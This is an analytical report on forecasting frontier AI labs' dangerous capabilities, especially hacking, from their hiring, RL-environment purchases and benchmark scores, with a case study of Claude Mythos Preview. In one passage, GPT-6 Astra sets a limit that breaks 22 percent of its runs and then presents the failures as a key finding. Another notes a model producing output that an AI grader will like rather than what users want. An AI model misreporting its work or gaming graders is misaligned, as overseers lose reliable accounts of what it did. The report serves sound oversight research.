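Job postings for testers can still contain useful forecasts. In *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)*, Anthropic wrote that it expected models to reach expert or even superhuman level in several areas of cybersecurity during 2026. A lab has an incentive to make a job sound urgent, but its staff also see models before the public does. An outsider can learn more about when models might gain hacking skills from this forecast than from the existence of the vacancy.

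Safeguard postings are more ambiguous about timing, because a lab may be hiring to address a danger it expects soon or one it has already found. Anthropic was already applying its CB-1 protections to some models, so some of the 32 openings in July may have been a response to existing models rather than preparation for future ones.

The categories also overlap. The cyber red team job involves both testing models and building tools that let AI find and repair software weaknesses autonomously, and Anthropic welcomes experience in developing exploits. As Millidge pointed out, a lab may be able to turn its hacking tests into training environments. This posting therefore isn't proof of targeted training, but what the team builds could still be used to improve a model.

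### What counts of openings leave out

Denain and Hutcheson warn that a single listing may lead to one hire, ten or none, and that a team with 20 openings could be large and growing or might not exist yet. Listings can also stay up for years. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, a page from a job-tracking service, showed 749 open roles at OpenAI on August 21, 2026. The oldest had been open for 3.2 years, and the tenth oldest for 1.8. A count on a single day therefore mixes new priorities with old ones, and the first appearance of a new kind of job is a better signal than the total.

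Job counts are hard to compare because sources categorize jobs differently. An anonymous tracker, *What frontier AI labs*, put data jobs at 29 percent of xAI's openings. Its other figures imply about 250 openings in total, which would make more than 70 of them data jobs. The March study counted 27 human data jobs. xAI may have expanded its hiring, or the tracker may have used a broader definition.

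Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's job postings, which makes it easier to establish when a job first appeared. A forecaster can then write down a prediction about the next model and check it later. Existing research mostly uses job postings for other purposes. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses them to measure demand for AI developers. That supports treating postings as evidence of the skills employers want now, but it doesn't establish that they can predict new technology.

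Finding no postings is weak evidence that a lab isn't building a skill. The lab may move existing staff to the work, recruit privately, or advertise for "novel verticals" without specifying them. It may also buy tasks from outside suppliers that hire the specialists themselves.

Automation may weaken the signal further. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked, and hiring managers were increasingly emphasising autonomy and judgement over technical domain expertise. These findings cover the whole company, and RL teams may still need specialists to write and check tasks. But if agents take over much of that work, a lab could start training in a new domain without advertising for specialists in it.

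## What do purchases of training environments and data reveal?

Purchases of training tasks should be stronger evidence of where a model will improve than job postings are. A lab that advertises for an accountant may only need someone to do its books, but a lab that buys a thousand accounting exercises almost certainly means to train or test a model on them. Purchases are also harder to see, because labs publish their vacancies but not their supply contracts. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from the companies that sell to the labs.

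### Who sells to the labs

In January 2026, Barber and Denain described a young market with several kinds of seller. Some start-ups build only RL environments. Older data companies such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing used to supply mainly human-labelled data, but now sell environments too. One founder said these companies' main advantage was that "they have the guys", meaning they can staff a large project faster than a lab could hire. Software companies probably also help labs build tasks around their own products, as Shopify and Stripe may be doing with OpenAI.

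In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) report more than 35 environment companies, almost all with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic buys from more than a dozen of these companies, often as a start-up's first customer, while OpenAI uses fewer suppliers but spends more on data overall. At Google DeepMind, individual research teams buy their own environments, mostly tasks in coding and computer use. Because Anthropic spreads its orders, more outsiders know something about its priorities, though each supplier sees only its own part.

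Mathematics and coding came first because their answers are easy to check. Coding was still in heavy demand in January, but one interviewee thought demand for mathematics might be shrinking. The main growth was in enterprise workflows, which are office tasks such as filing an expense report or updating customer records. Buyers also increasingly wanted long tasks that require an agent to use several programs.

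Both trends continued through the year. In July, Bespoke Labs announced that it had raised $40 million to build simulated firms with support tickets and email threads, according to *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026). Its backers included people who work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In October, another start-up, Plato, raised $16 million to simulate whole jobs, according to *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026).

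The clearest case is in finance. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) profiled a company that tests models on financial work, finds where they fail, and builds environments aimed at those gaps. In August, Halluminate gave seven frontier models 88 tasks from a simulated company acquisition, and the best model averaged 51 percent. The company's chief executive told Shao that four of the top five American labs with closed models were paying customers, though the article didn't name them. An outsider who read this in October could reasonably expect the next generation of models to be better at checking a takeover target's books.

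### What a dangerous programme would cost

Most of the prices below come from Barber and Denain's interviewees. Kourabi and Patel supplied the price for replicas of simple websites and report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them.

| Purchase | Usual price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000; rarely, $20,000 |
| Replica of a simple website | About $20,000 |
| Replica of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
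| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

Later reporting from China suggests similar prices for a related product, records of real users' actions. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an account of the Chinese data industry, lists prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) per record, and around 10,000 yuan for a record that covers a complete piece of work.

The best-known figure for a lab's total spending on RL environments is much larger. In September 2025, the news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Actual spending may have been different, but the figure helps in judging how visible a single programme would be within a lab's total spending.

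If a lab with a budget of $1 billion bought 1,000 hacking tasks, nobody could detect the purchase by watching its total spending. At $2,000 each, the top of the usual range, the tasks would cost $2 million, or 0.2 percent of the budget. Exclusive rights, which would keep competitors from training on the same tasks, would raise the cost to between $8 million and $10 million, still no more than 1 percent. At $200 each without exclusivity, the tasks would cost $200,000.

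A larger programme would be easier to notice, at least if the lab bought it at these prices. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks to train its V3.2 model, according to Kourabi and Patel. At $2,000 each, they would cost about $49 million, or 5 percent of the same budget. But DeepSeek extracted its tasks from GitHub, the main public site for sharing code, so it did not need to buy them individually.

How a lab divides its spending between domains is more informative than how much it spends in total. A lab could increase its investment in a dangerous capability tenfold, for example by raising its spending on hacking tasks from $2 million to $20 million, while keeping its total budget at $1 billion. It could also double its total budget just to make its models better at working with spreadsheets.

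Labs' spending on training data tends to become public only as totals. For example, EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* relays a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. The estimate doesn't separate RL environments from other data, let alone training in hacking from training in accounting. Unless labs disclose the split, outsiders have to infer it from what individual suppliers specialise in.

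Computing costs don't reveal a small programme either. Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, estimates that a lab spends around $2,400 on computation for each task during RL. At that rate, 1,000 tasks would cost $2.4 million, or about 0.01% of the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI is projected to spend on computation for research and development in 2026.

### Tasks have to be learnable

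The timing of a purchase also depends on what the model can already do, since RL needs tasks that the model sometimes passes. Barber and Denain's interviewees put the minimum pass rate at 2 or 3 percent, or at one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

These two requirements are closely related. If a model passes a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it passes at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For 64 attempts, this gives:

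| Pass rate on each attempt | Chance of at least one success in 64 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6% |
| 0.5% | 27% |
| 2% | 73% |
| 5% | 96% |

At a pass rate of 0.1 percent, the lab would usually pay for 64 attempts without getting a single success to reinforce. At 2 percent, it would usually get at least one. As an upper limit, one of Barber and Denain's sources suggested discarding a task once the model passes it about 70 percent of the time and moving on to harder ones. We can call the useful range between these limits the learnability window.

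A lab that buys RL tasks in a domain therefore probably has a model that already succeeds there occasionally, though Barber and Denain do not draw this inference themselves. The purchase suggests that the model will soon succeed reliably. That can still be a useful warning, because an attacker has much more use for a model that succeeds nine times in ten than for one that succeeds once in fifty. But the purchase comes after the skill first appears, so it gives less lead time than it would if labs bought tasks for skills their models completely lacked.

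Turing's *The security evaluation environment frontier labs actually need* advertises security exercises in which a model has to make a working change to a live computer system. Turing calibrates them so that four frontier models succeed at most 25 percent of the time when given four tries. If the tries were independent, that limit would correspond to about 7 percent per try, well above the minimum that buyers want. Some of the tasks may be much harder, since Turing states no lower limit. Still, a lab that bought them for RL would presumably expect its model to solve a fair number already.

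Suppliers' descriptions of their work also suggest a lead time of months at most. Halluminate's chief executive estimates that its environments must double in complexity every six to eight months to remain useful for training. A lab that bought tasks suited to its current model and waited a year to use them would find many too easy, so it has good reason to use them quickly.

An order may include some tasks that are still too hard for the model, so a purchase doesn't show that the model has a foothold on every task in it. One interviewee described a possible mix of tasks with pass rates of 0, 5 and 30 percent. A few impossible-looking tasks in an order are normal, but an order consisting only of such tasks would waste money.

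Supervised fine-tuning is the more important exception, because the model doesn't have to succeed at anything first. A security expert could write a complete solution to a problem that the model has never solved, and the lab could train on that. Purchases of expert demonstrations might give earlier warning than purchases of RL tasks. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs behind the frontier are more interested in supervised fine-tuning, partly because large-scale RL is hard to set up. The same order could therefore mean different things depending on which lab placed it.

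### Watching who recruits the experts

In specialised domains, practitioners usually write the training tasks. According to Kourabi and Patel, software engineers build the environment, while doctors, lawyers or bankers design the tasks, write the expected solutions and specify how to score them. Labs find these practitioners through expert-data firms such as Mercor, Surge and Handshake, typically on contracts of at least three months.

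Mercor's payments to contractors show how much labour goes into training data. The company had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 percent of it from companies that build foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. These figures come from a financial document that The Information obtained and 茄子 (2026) summarised in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*. Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, which would be about $410 million in six months.

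An expert-data firm that needs thousands of specialists can't recruit them entirely in private, so outsiders could watch which professions it is looking for. A sudden search for people who write exploits, or for virologists who have grown dangerous viruses, might reveal a lab's interest or work it has outsourced, even if the lab itself advertised nothing.

Environment companies also recruit specialists directly. Preference Model, whose founding team came from Anthropic's data team, has advertised for security engineers to build RL environments that teach models to solve real cybersecurity problems. The domain is specific and the engineer will build environments, which answers two of the three questions we asked about labs' postings. The third remains open because Preference Model mentions partnerships with "leading AI labs" but doesn't identify them or promise that the tasks will go into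 released models.

Even the contractors may not know who the customer is. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on people who train AI systems, describes a former journalist, Katya, who took a job with Mercor. Managers referred only to "the client" and never told her what the project was for. They paused it two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. Anyone who treated her recruitment as a sign of a lab's plans would have counted a project that was soon cancelled.

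The same contractors increasingly work for customers outside the labs. When Mercor raised $750 million in November, Foody (2026) wrote in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company now serves software developers and large corporations from the same network of experts. Mercor expects foundation-model companies to account for less than a third of its revenue by 2030. It is also looking for business in China, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. If Mercor advertised for network-security specialists today, the customer might be a frontier lab or a bank that wants an agent to guard its systems.

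A fall in recruitment is no easier to interpret. It might mean that models can now write and grade their own exercises in the domain, which would be important. But a lab may also have run short of money, moved the work in-house or fallen out with its supplier. Scale AI was once one of the biggest suppliers to several labs, but they largely stopped using it after Meta bought a large stake, because they didn't want Meta to see what data they were requesting. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor lost Meta's business after a data breach. Neither change is evidence of which skills the buyers wanted. To reduce this noise, an observer would have to follow many firms and look for the same specialism appearing or disappearing across them.

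### Unknown uses and late news

An outsider who learns of a purchase in a dangerous domain may still not know how the lab will use the tasks. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be "pretty hard to answer" whether customers used the company's environments for RL or to produce examples for supervised fine-tuning. A lab can also use the same environment as a test. An employee of another environment start-up estimated that requests for training outnumbered requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one, so a given purchase is probably for training. This is less certain for hacking or virology, where labs have to test their models against capability thresholds and might buy tasks only to run those tests.

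Some purchases are also worthless. One lab researcher complained to Barber and Denain of "useless bad environments", often buggy copies of websites. 虎嗅网's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an investigation of the Chinese market, describes a 5 million yuan order that passed through layers of subcontractors until the pay was only 1.5 to 3 yuan an item. The first 5 percent of the data was good and the rest was padding. Chinese labs have responded by training with and without each supplier's data and permanently dropping suppliers whose data doesn't help. A repeat order is therefore better evidence than a first one, because the buyer has probably checked that the first one worked.

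News of a purchase can also arrive too late to give any warning. On May 21, 2026, the security company Bugcrowd (2026) launched a collection of RL environments in which models find, exploit and fix real software flaws. It said in its press release that "leading LLM providers" were already using them, without naming the providers or saying when they had started. This is among the most direct public evidence that labs buy training in a dangerous capability, but it came more than a month after Anthropic had described Claude Mythos Preview's ability to break into operating systems and browsers.

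SiliconANGLE's *Bugcrowd launches reinforcement learning environments to train AI on real software vulnerabilities* (2026) traces the product to Bugcrowd's acquisition of another security company, Mayhem Security, the previous November. Observers could have noticed the acquisition, but it became a meaningful clue about AI training only once people knew what Bugcrowd had built with it, because a security company has many other reasons to buy a business that tests software automatically.

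Bugcrowd's offer also weakens the idea that targeted training takes months to prepare. The company advertises hundreds of thousands of ready-made environments and claims that with them a lab can start training in weeks instead of spending years on engineering. This is a marketing claim, and a lab would still have to check the environments for loopholes. But if the claim is roughly right, a lab could decide to improve its model's hacking ability and begin training before outsiders could notice.

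### Building in-house

The most direct way for a lab to keep a programme quiet is to do the work in-house instead of buying from suppliers. Barber and Denain reported a shift in this direction, which also saves labs the supplier's profit margin. In some domains, such as AI research, labs have the expertise themselves. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI is building an in-house human data team to reduce its reliance on Surge, Mercor and Handshake.

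Labs may have the most reason to keep purchases confidential when they involve dangerous capabilities. A lab loses little if a competitor learns that it is buying accounting tasks, which everyone else is buying too. But news that it was paying people to teach a model to write exploits could attract regulators' attention and alarm customers. If labs respond to these incentives, the purchases that outsiders hear about will underrepresent dangerous capabilities.

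Free material makes it easier for labs to build training environments in-house, at least for software. Kourabi and Patel describe an automated process that began with 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub and produced 21,336 usable tasks. A model wrote the installation instructions, and the process kept only tasks where a test failed before the fix and passed after it. Public records of security flaws can also be a source of tasks, and Bugcrowd says it built its whole collection from open-source software.

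Academic researchers have shown that training environments can teach models to hack. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* describes an environment based on capture-the-flag exercises, in which players break into deliberately weak systems to find a hidden piece of text. A model with 32 billion parameters trained there solved 31.9 percent of test problems on the first try, about as well as some much larger models of 2025. The researchers stress that they did not depend on costly proprietary systems. A frontier lab has far more engineers and computing power, and could do the same without buying anything from an outside supplier.

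Finding no purchases is weak evidence that a lab isn't training a dangerous skill. It is weakest for hacking, where the raw material is free and a program can do the grading. Labs have fewer ways to avoid outside suppliers when tasks need scarce specialists or physical experiments. Even then, a lab can hire the specialists itself, which may show up in its job postings instead.

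## What does it mean when a lab targets a benchmark?

A lab targets a benchmark when it chooses training data or tasks to raise its score on that particular test. Labs publish their benchmark scores but keep their supply contracts private, so the pattern of scores may reveal targeting even if outsiders never hear about the hiring or purchases involved.

### From test to training task

A lab can train a model for a benchmark without using any of the benchmark's own problems. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, the model has to make failing tests pass without breaking anything else, as in the bug-fixing example. A lab that wants a higher score can set up the same kind of problem in thousands of other repositories, grade the solutions the same way, and run RL until the score stops rising.

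Suppliers do copy benchmarks. One founder told Barber and Denain that coding environments had started as simple tasks in the style of SWE-bench Verified and were becoming more like real engineering work. Prime Intellect, which hosts a public collection of environments, offered bounties for new ones, including some based on prominent benchmarks.

Targeting is different from leakage, in which the test's questions and answers get into the training data and the model can recall the answers instead of working them out. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares targeting to teaching a high-school student to the SAT. That student does learn some mathematics, though perhaps less than the score suggests, while a student who has seen the answers may have learned none. Similarly, a rise in a model's score on a hacking test would be a false alarm if leakage caused it, but if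 targeting did, the model would probably have gained at least some hacking skill.

Checks for leakage don't detect targeting. *Claude Mythos Preview*, an online summary of the model's system card, reports that Anthropic rescored the model's coding tests after removing problems it might have seen, and the gains remained. But that filter wouldn't catch training on newly written tasks in the same format. The model also scored 97.6 percent on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which took place after its training data ended. That makes leakage unlikely, but Anthropic could have trained the model on thousands of older olympiad problems.

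### Inferring targeting from leftover scores

Outsiders can look for targeting by checking whether a model is better in one domain than its general level would suggest. They fit a line relating general level to domain score in earlier models, use it to predict the new model's domain score, and subtract the prediction from the actual score. In this invented example, the line that best fits models A to D is domain score = general level − 70.

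| Model | General level | Predicted domain score | Actual domain score | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 30 | 31 | +1 |
| B | 110 | 40 | 37 | −3 |
| C | 120 | 50 | 53 | +3 |
| D | 130 | 60 | 59 | −1 |
| E (new) | 140 | 70 | 88 | +18 |

From general progress alone, Model E should have scored about 11 points higher than Model D, but it scored 29 points higher. The 18-point difference is six times the largest earlier prediction error, which suggests that something specific to the domain happened between D and E.

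For real models, the general level can be measured with Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives overall scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On the software engineering version of the index, Astra scores 164 and Fable 167. Astra is therefore five points worse at software, relative to Fable, than the overall scores would suggest. That fits the investment in coding shown by Anthropic's job postings. The same comparison is possible for hacking, because Epoch AI also publishes a cybersecurity version.

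A large leftover is suggestive, but it can have other causes. One is chance, especially if the observer checks many tests and picks the most striking result. If each of 18 independent tests had a 5 percent chance of producing an unusual leftover by luck, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95^18, or about 60 percent.

The way a test is run can matter even more. EconoTimes reported in October that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, with the organiser's standard software and 99.9 percent with an adapter for the provider. Comparing the higher figure with other models' standard results would show a large unexplained gap that had nothing to do with training. Some benchmarks are also unsound. In October, Mantell and Stewart reported that Epoch AI had approved one benchmark, found flaws in three and lacked the information to judge four others.

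A small leftover doesn't rule out targeting either. If a lab targets every domain, its models' general level rises too, and no single domain stands out. Safeguards can also hide a model's skill in dangerous domains. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes a test of Claude Fable 5 by Vals AI, a testing company, on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model scored 93.18 percent when an older model, Opus 4.8, answered the questions that Fable 5 refused. When refusals counted as failures, the score fell to 55.56 percent. Someone using the second figure would conclude that the model was unusually weak at science.

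The method also needs a finished model, so it can't warn of the first jump, though it may help warn of the next one. A lab that has just gained 18 points in a domain probably has working tasks and graders there, and will probably use them again.

### The GraphWalks jump

GraphWalks, a test OpenAI published in 2025, is a real example of an unexplained jump. *TrajLong* (2026), a study of training models on long inputs, describes the set-up. The prompt lists the links in a network, and the model has to find particular points. In the breadth-first search version, it starts at one point, finds every point one link away, then every point two links away, and so on. The points' names are meaningless strings of digits and letters, so general knowledge doesn't help. The longest prompts run from 256,000 to a million tokens.

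In April 2026 Mythos Preview scored 80.0 percent on these longest prompts. The table compares this gain over its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, with some other gains that Anthropic reported.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| USA Mathematical Olympiad 2026 | 42.3% | 97.6% | 55.3 |
| GraphWalks, breadth-first search | 38.7% | 80.0% | 41.3 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 27.1% | 59.0% | 31.9 |
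| SWE-bench Pro | 53.4% | 77.8% | 24.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.8% | 93.9% | 13.1 |

Only the olympiad gain was larger. There, Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had scored 95.2 percent, according to *Section 6* of the same online summary. On GraphWalks, GPT-5.4 scored 21.4 percent, 58.6 points behind Mythos Preview. For comparison, R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) found that Mythos Preview led its best competitor on 17 of 18 tests, by a median of 13.1 points.

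Millidge suspects that Anthropic had started training on synthetic tasks similar to GraphWalks, though he stresses that he has no inside information. Such tasks would make a model track facts scattered across a very long prompt, as it must in a large code repository. He guesses that Anthropic used them early in post-training, as a warm-up for more serious coding training. If so, the high GraphWalks score was a side effect of preparing the model for long programming tasks, and the lab may not have cared about the benchmark itself.

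Training of this kind is certainly possible, because a program can generate as many networks as a lab wants and work out the correct answers. *Call Neighbours Yourself* (2026) describes RL on graph walks in which most early attempts fail, so the grader awards partial credit to give the model something to learn from. A correct answer scores 1 in the right format and 0.6 in the wrong one. A wrong answer can score 0.3 if the model followed the format and uncovered at least one useful part of the network.

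The rival explanation is a new architecture. Mythos was rumoured to be a looped transformer, which runs its calculations through the same layers several times before it answers. Wang (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Model to ‘Think’?*, calls this speculation but considers the GraphWalks jump consistent with it. A breadth-first search repeats one step many times, so looping might well help. Millidge strongly doubts this explanation, but it isn't far-fetched, since Latent Space, an AI newsletter, later described GPT-6 Astra as "lightly looped".

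GSM-Infinite, one of the tests used in *TrajLong*, could help decide between the two explanations. It consists of arithmetic problems in which researchers can vary the amount of reasoning and the amount of distracting text separately. If looping caused the jump, Mythos Preview's advantage should grow mainly as the problems need more steps. If Anthropic trained it to search long prompts, the advantage should grow mainly as the prompts get longer. Until someone reports such a comparison, Millidge's explanation is plausible but unproven.

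### The tests labs publish and build

Labs choose which results to advertise. In April, Millidge warned that cyberattacks could become a general benchmark on which labs compete. By October, OpenAI was presenting a hacking score as an achievement in the same way as a mathematics score. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a perfect score on ExploitBench, a hacking test, alongside 98 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3.

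An advertised score gives little warning, because labs publish it when they release the model. A perfect score also leaves no room to measure further progress. Tests on which models still do badly are more useful for forecasting. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, for instance, includes results from a simulated robotics test that the company ran itself. That is weak evidence of an interest in robotics, but anyone can check whether the next model scores higher.

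Labs also prefer to report flattering results. OpenAI reported no score for GPT-6 Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, lists nine tests that OpenAI featured for the later GPT-6.2 and notes that the selection favoured OpenAI. A missing score may mean that the lab ignored the domain, or that it tried to improve there and failed.

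A new benchmark would give the earliest warning if a lab built it before investing in the skill. Anthropic did something close to this in April 2026, although it aimed to make its models safer. Mythos Preview's system card introduced a test of how models handle requests about illegal and controlled substances. Mythos Preview responded inappropriately more than 25 percent of the time, compared with less than 5 percent for Opus 4.6. Anthropic wrote that it had added the test "in order to drive and measure improvements", so a reader could expect later models to do better. GraphWalks is another case if Millidge is right about it, because OpenAI published the test in 2025 and Anthropic's score jumped in April 2026. Neither case involves a dangerous capability, and a lab is unlikely to announce so openly that it wants to improve at one.

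### Safety tests as training material

To test a model for a dangerous skill, a lab needs realistic tasks, a setting in which the model can attempt them, and a way to score the result. An RL environment has the same parts. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic built a new test of whether the model could run an online influence campaign on its own. The test simulated social media platforms, gave the model tools, and included moderation and opposition for it to overcome. Anthropic ran it on a version of the model with reduced harmlessness training. The two scenarios were a campaign to suppress voter turnout for a candidate and a campaign to polarise a country.

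Two scenarios are far too few for training. A lab would need many more, of varied difficulty, and a grader that the model could not easily trick. But the simulated platforms would already exist, and adding scenarios is easier than building the first one. A lab that has tested its models' hacking ability for years has presumably done much more of this preparation.

Safety tests are therefore weak evidence that a lab is training the skill they measure. A lab that wants to build hacking skill needs hacking tests, and so does a lab that only wants to guard against it. Suppose that nine in ten labs building the skill make such tests, and eight in ten labs only guarding against it do too. Learning that a lab has made one then barely raises the odds that it is training the skill. Treating the tests as suspicious could also discourage labs from publishing them. The number of tasks may be more informative,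 since a few hundred are usually enough to measure a skill, and a lab with tens of thousands is more likely to be training on them.

Commercial benchmarks now cover some of the same domains. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe a test of the work for which they think frontier models will be most valuable, including cybersecurity, biology and improving AI itself. Fourteen data companies helped make its 206 tasks. A lab could target this benchmark simply to impress customers and still end up with a more dangerous model.

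### High scores and usable skill

A model may be less useful than its high score suggests, and Epoch AI has tried to measure the difference on its own work. In October it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research reports. Each model received a workspace, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt without human help. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, each meeting an average of 65 percent of the grading criteria. Hong and colleagues point out that Epoch would still have rejected or revised every one of those pieces of work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of its runs could not return an answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about the models it was studying.

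In November, Hong tested their successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, along with four other models (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). The two tied for first on Epoch's index, but none of the six met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

The shortfall is consistent with the labs having trained these models to the tests, but Hong and colleagues also note that benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade, which could also explain it. Mowshowitz offers another explanation for GPT-6.2 Astra. He finds it excellent at very hard problems but poor at working out what the user wants, and he thinks it is good at producing what an AI grader will like, which may not be what the user wants. Models that are level on an index can also differ on a particular set of work tasks. On GDPx, GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, well ahead of Fable 5.2, despite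 weak results in software engineering.

Other comparisons also show a large gap between tests and paid work. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5 solved 88 percent of the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier. But the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that human judges considered its work as good as a paid professional's on only 15.8 percent of freelance projects, though that was nearly twice the rate of Opus 4.8.

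Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks than on those that required judgement. In hacking, it is easy to check whether an exploit works, but choosing a target and avoiding detection require more judgement. A lab could therefore raise its score on an exploit test without making its model much better at a complete attack. Even so, a skill that falls short of an employer's standard may be good enough for a criminal. An employer has to find and fix the mistakes in each piece of work, whereas an attacker can often let a model try many times and use the one attempt that succeeds.

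## Did Anthropic's investments give warning of Mythos Preview's hacking skill?

Claude Mythos Preview is the best test so far of whether a lab's investments can warn of a dangerous capability. Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 2026, but considered it too good at hacking to release to the public. During the previous six months, the company had publicly described its efforts to improve its models' cybersecurity skills and advertised for people to help. Several groups then measured what Mythos Preview could do, so we can compare those early signs with the result. The main uncertainty is whether the investment caused the skill.

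### What outsiders could see

Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (October 3, 2025) explained that the company's models had so far gained their hacking skills as a by-product of building generally useful assistants. Anthropic no longer wanted to rely on general progress to help defenders, so it had assigned a small research team to improve Claude Sonnet 4.5's cyber skills. The team worked on the model's ability to find vulnerabilities in code, patch them, and test simulated security systems for weaknesses. It avoided work that clearly favours attackers, such as advanced exploitation and writing malware.

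Sonnet 4.5 did much better than earlier models on Cybench, a set of challenges from capture-the-flag competitions. With ten attempts at each challenge, it solved 76.5 percent, compared with 35.9 percent for a model Anthropic released in February. Given 30 tries on CyberGym, which uses flaws in real open-source programs, it reproduced known vulnerabilities in 66.7 percent of programs and found previously unknown flaws in over 33 percent of projects. Anthropic did not separate the team's contribution from general gains, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from its targeted investment.

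Sonnet 4.5 already had the skills, so this disclosure could only help predict later models. It did so through Anthropic's promise to keep improving skills that help defenders.

The next sign was a job advertisement for a *Research Engineer* on Anthropic's Cybersecurity RL team. It offered $300,000 to $405,000 for someone to design RL environments and deliver the work into production training runs. A copy was on The Rundown AI's jobs site by mid-December 2025. The duties made the advertisement good evidence of targeted training in cybersecurity.

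The wording again emphasised defence. Anthropic listed secure coding and fixing vulnerabilities as areas of work, and suggested that applicants might include "white hat" hackers, who break into systems with permission to help protect them. But it also welcomed experience in building capture-the-flag competitions and cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks). That was a small hint that the training might include attacking, although defenders use the same exercises.

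Anthropic was advertising two other cyber jobs by early 2026. *Software Engineer, Cybersecurity Products*, online by January, sought engineers for a new effort to build security products. *Offensive Security Research Engineer, Safeguards*, online by February, warned that people might soon misuse language models to automate attacks that criminal groups now carry out themselves. It sought vulnerability researchers to help reduce that risk, which suggests that Anthropic expected models to have offensive skill, but not necessarily that Anthropic was training for that skill.

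### How large the jump was

Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Carlini and colleagues had tested whether the model could turn known flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. The team also ran both models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the crashes on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 never got beyond the third step, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth, complete control of the program, on ten fully patched targets.

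According to Anthropic's system card, almost every success in the Firefox test used the same two bugs, and the test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that limits what an attacker can reach. Mythos Preview still beat the older models when Anthropic removed those two bugs. It could exploit four distinct bugs in all, whereas Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and unreliably.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts the jump on a common scale. Epoch combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into a cyber version of its capabilities index. The underlying method, item response theory, estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so models can be compared even if they did not all take the same tests. In its usual form, the expected score is

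score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and a determines how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. A model scores 50 percent when its ability equals the difficulty. With a set to 1, a model 4 points above the difficulty scores about 98 percent and one 6 points above scores nearly 100 percent, so an easy test barely distinguishes them.

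Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on several existing tests, including Cybench. Newer tests left more room for improvement. In ExploitGym, for instance, models try to exploit 898 real flaws. ExploitGym estimates that only 60 to 70 percent of these flaws allow an attacker to run code of their choice, so Epoch AI counted success on 65 percent of all 898 as a full score. On that scale, Mythos Preview's 157 successes gave it a score of about 27 percent, and Opus 4.6's 15 gave it less than 3 percent.

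On the combined index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). The trend would have reached Mythos Preview's level in about November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, but Mythos Preview also led GPT-5.5 in individual tests.

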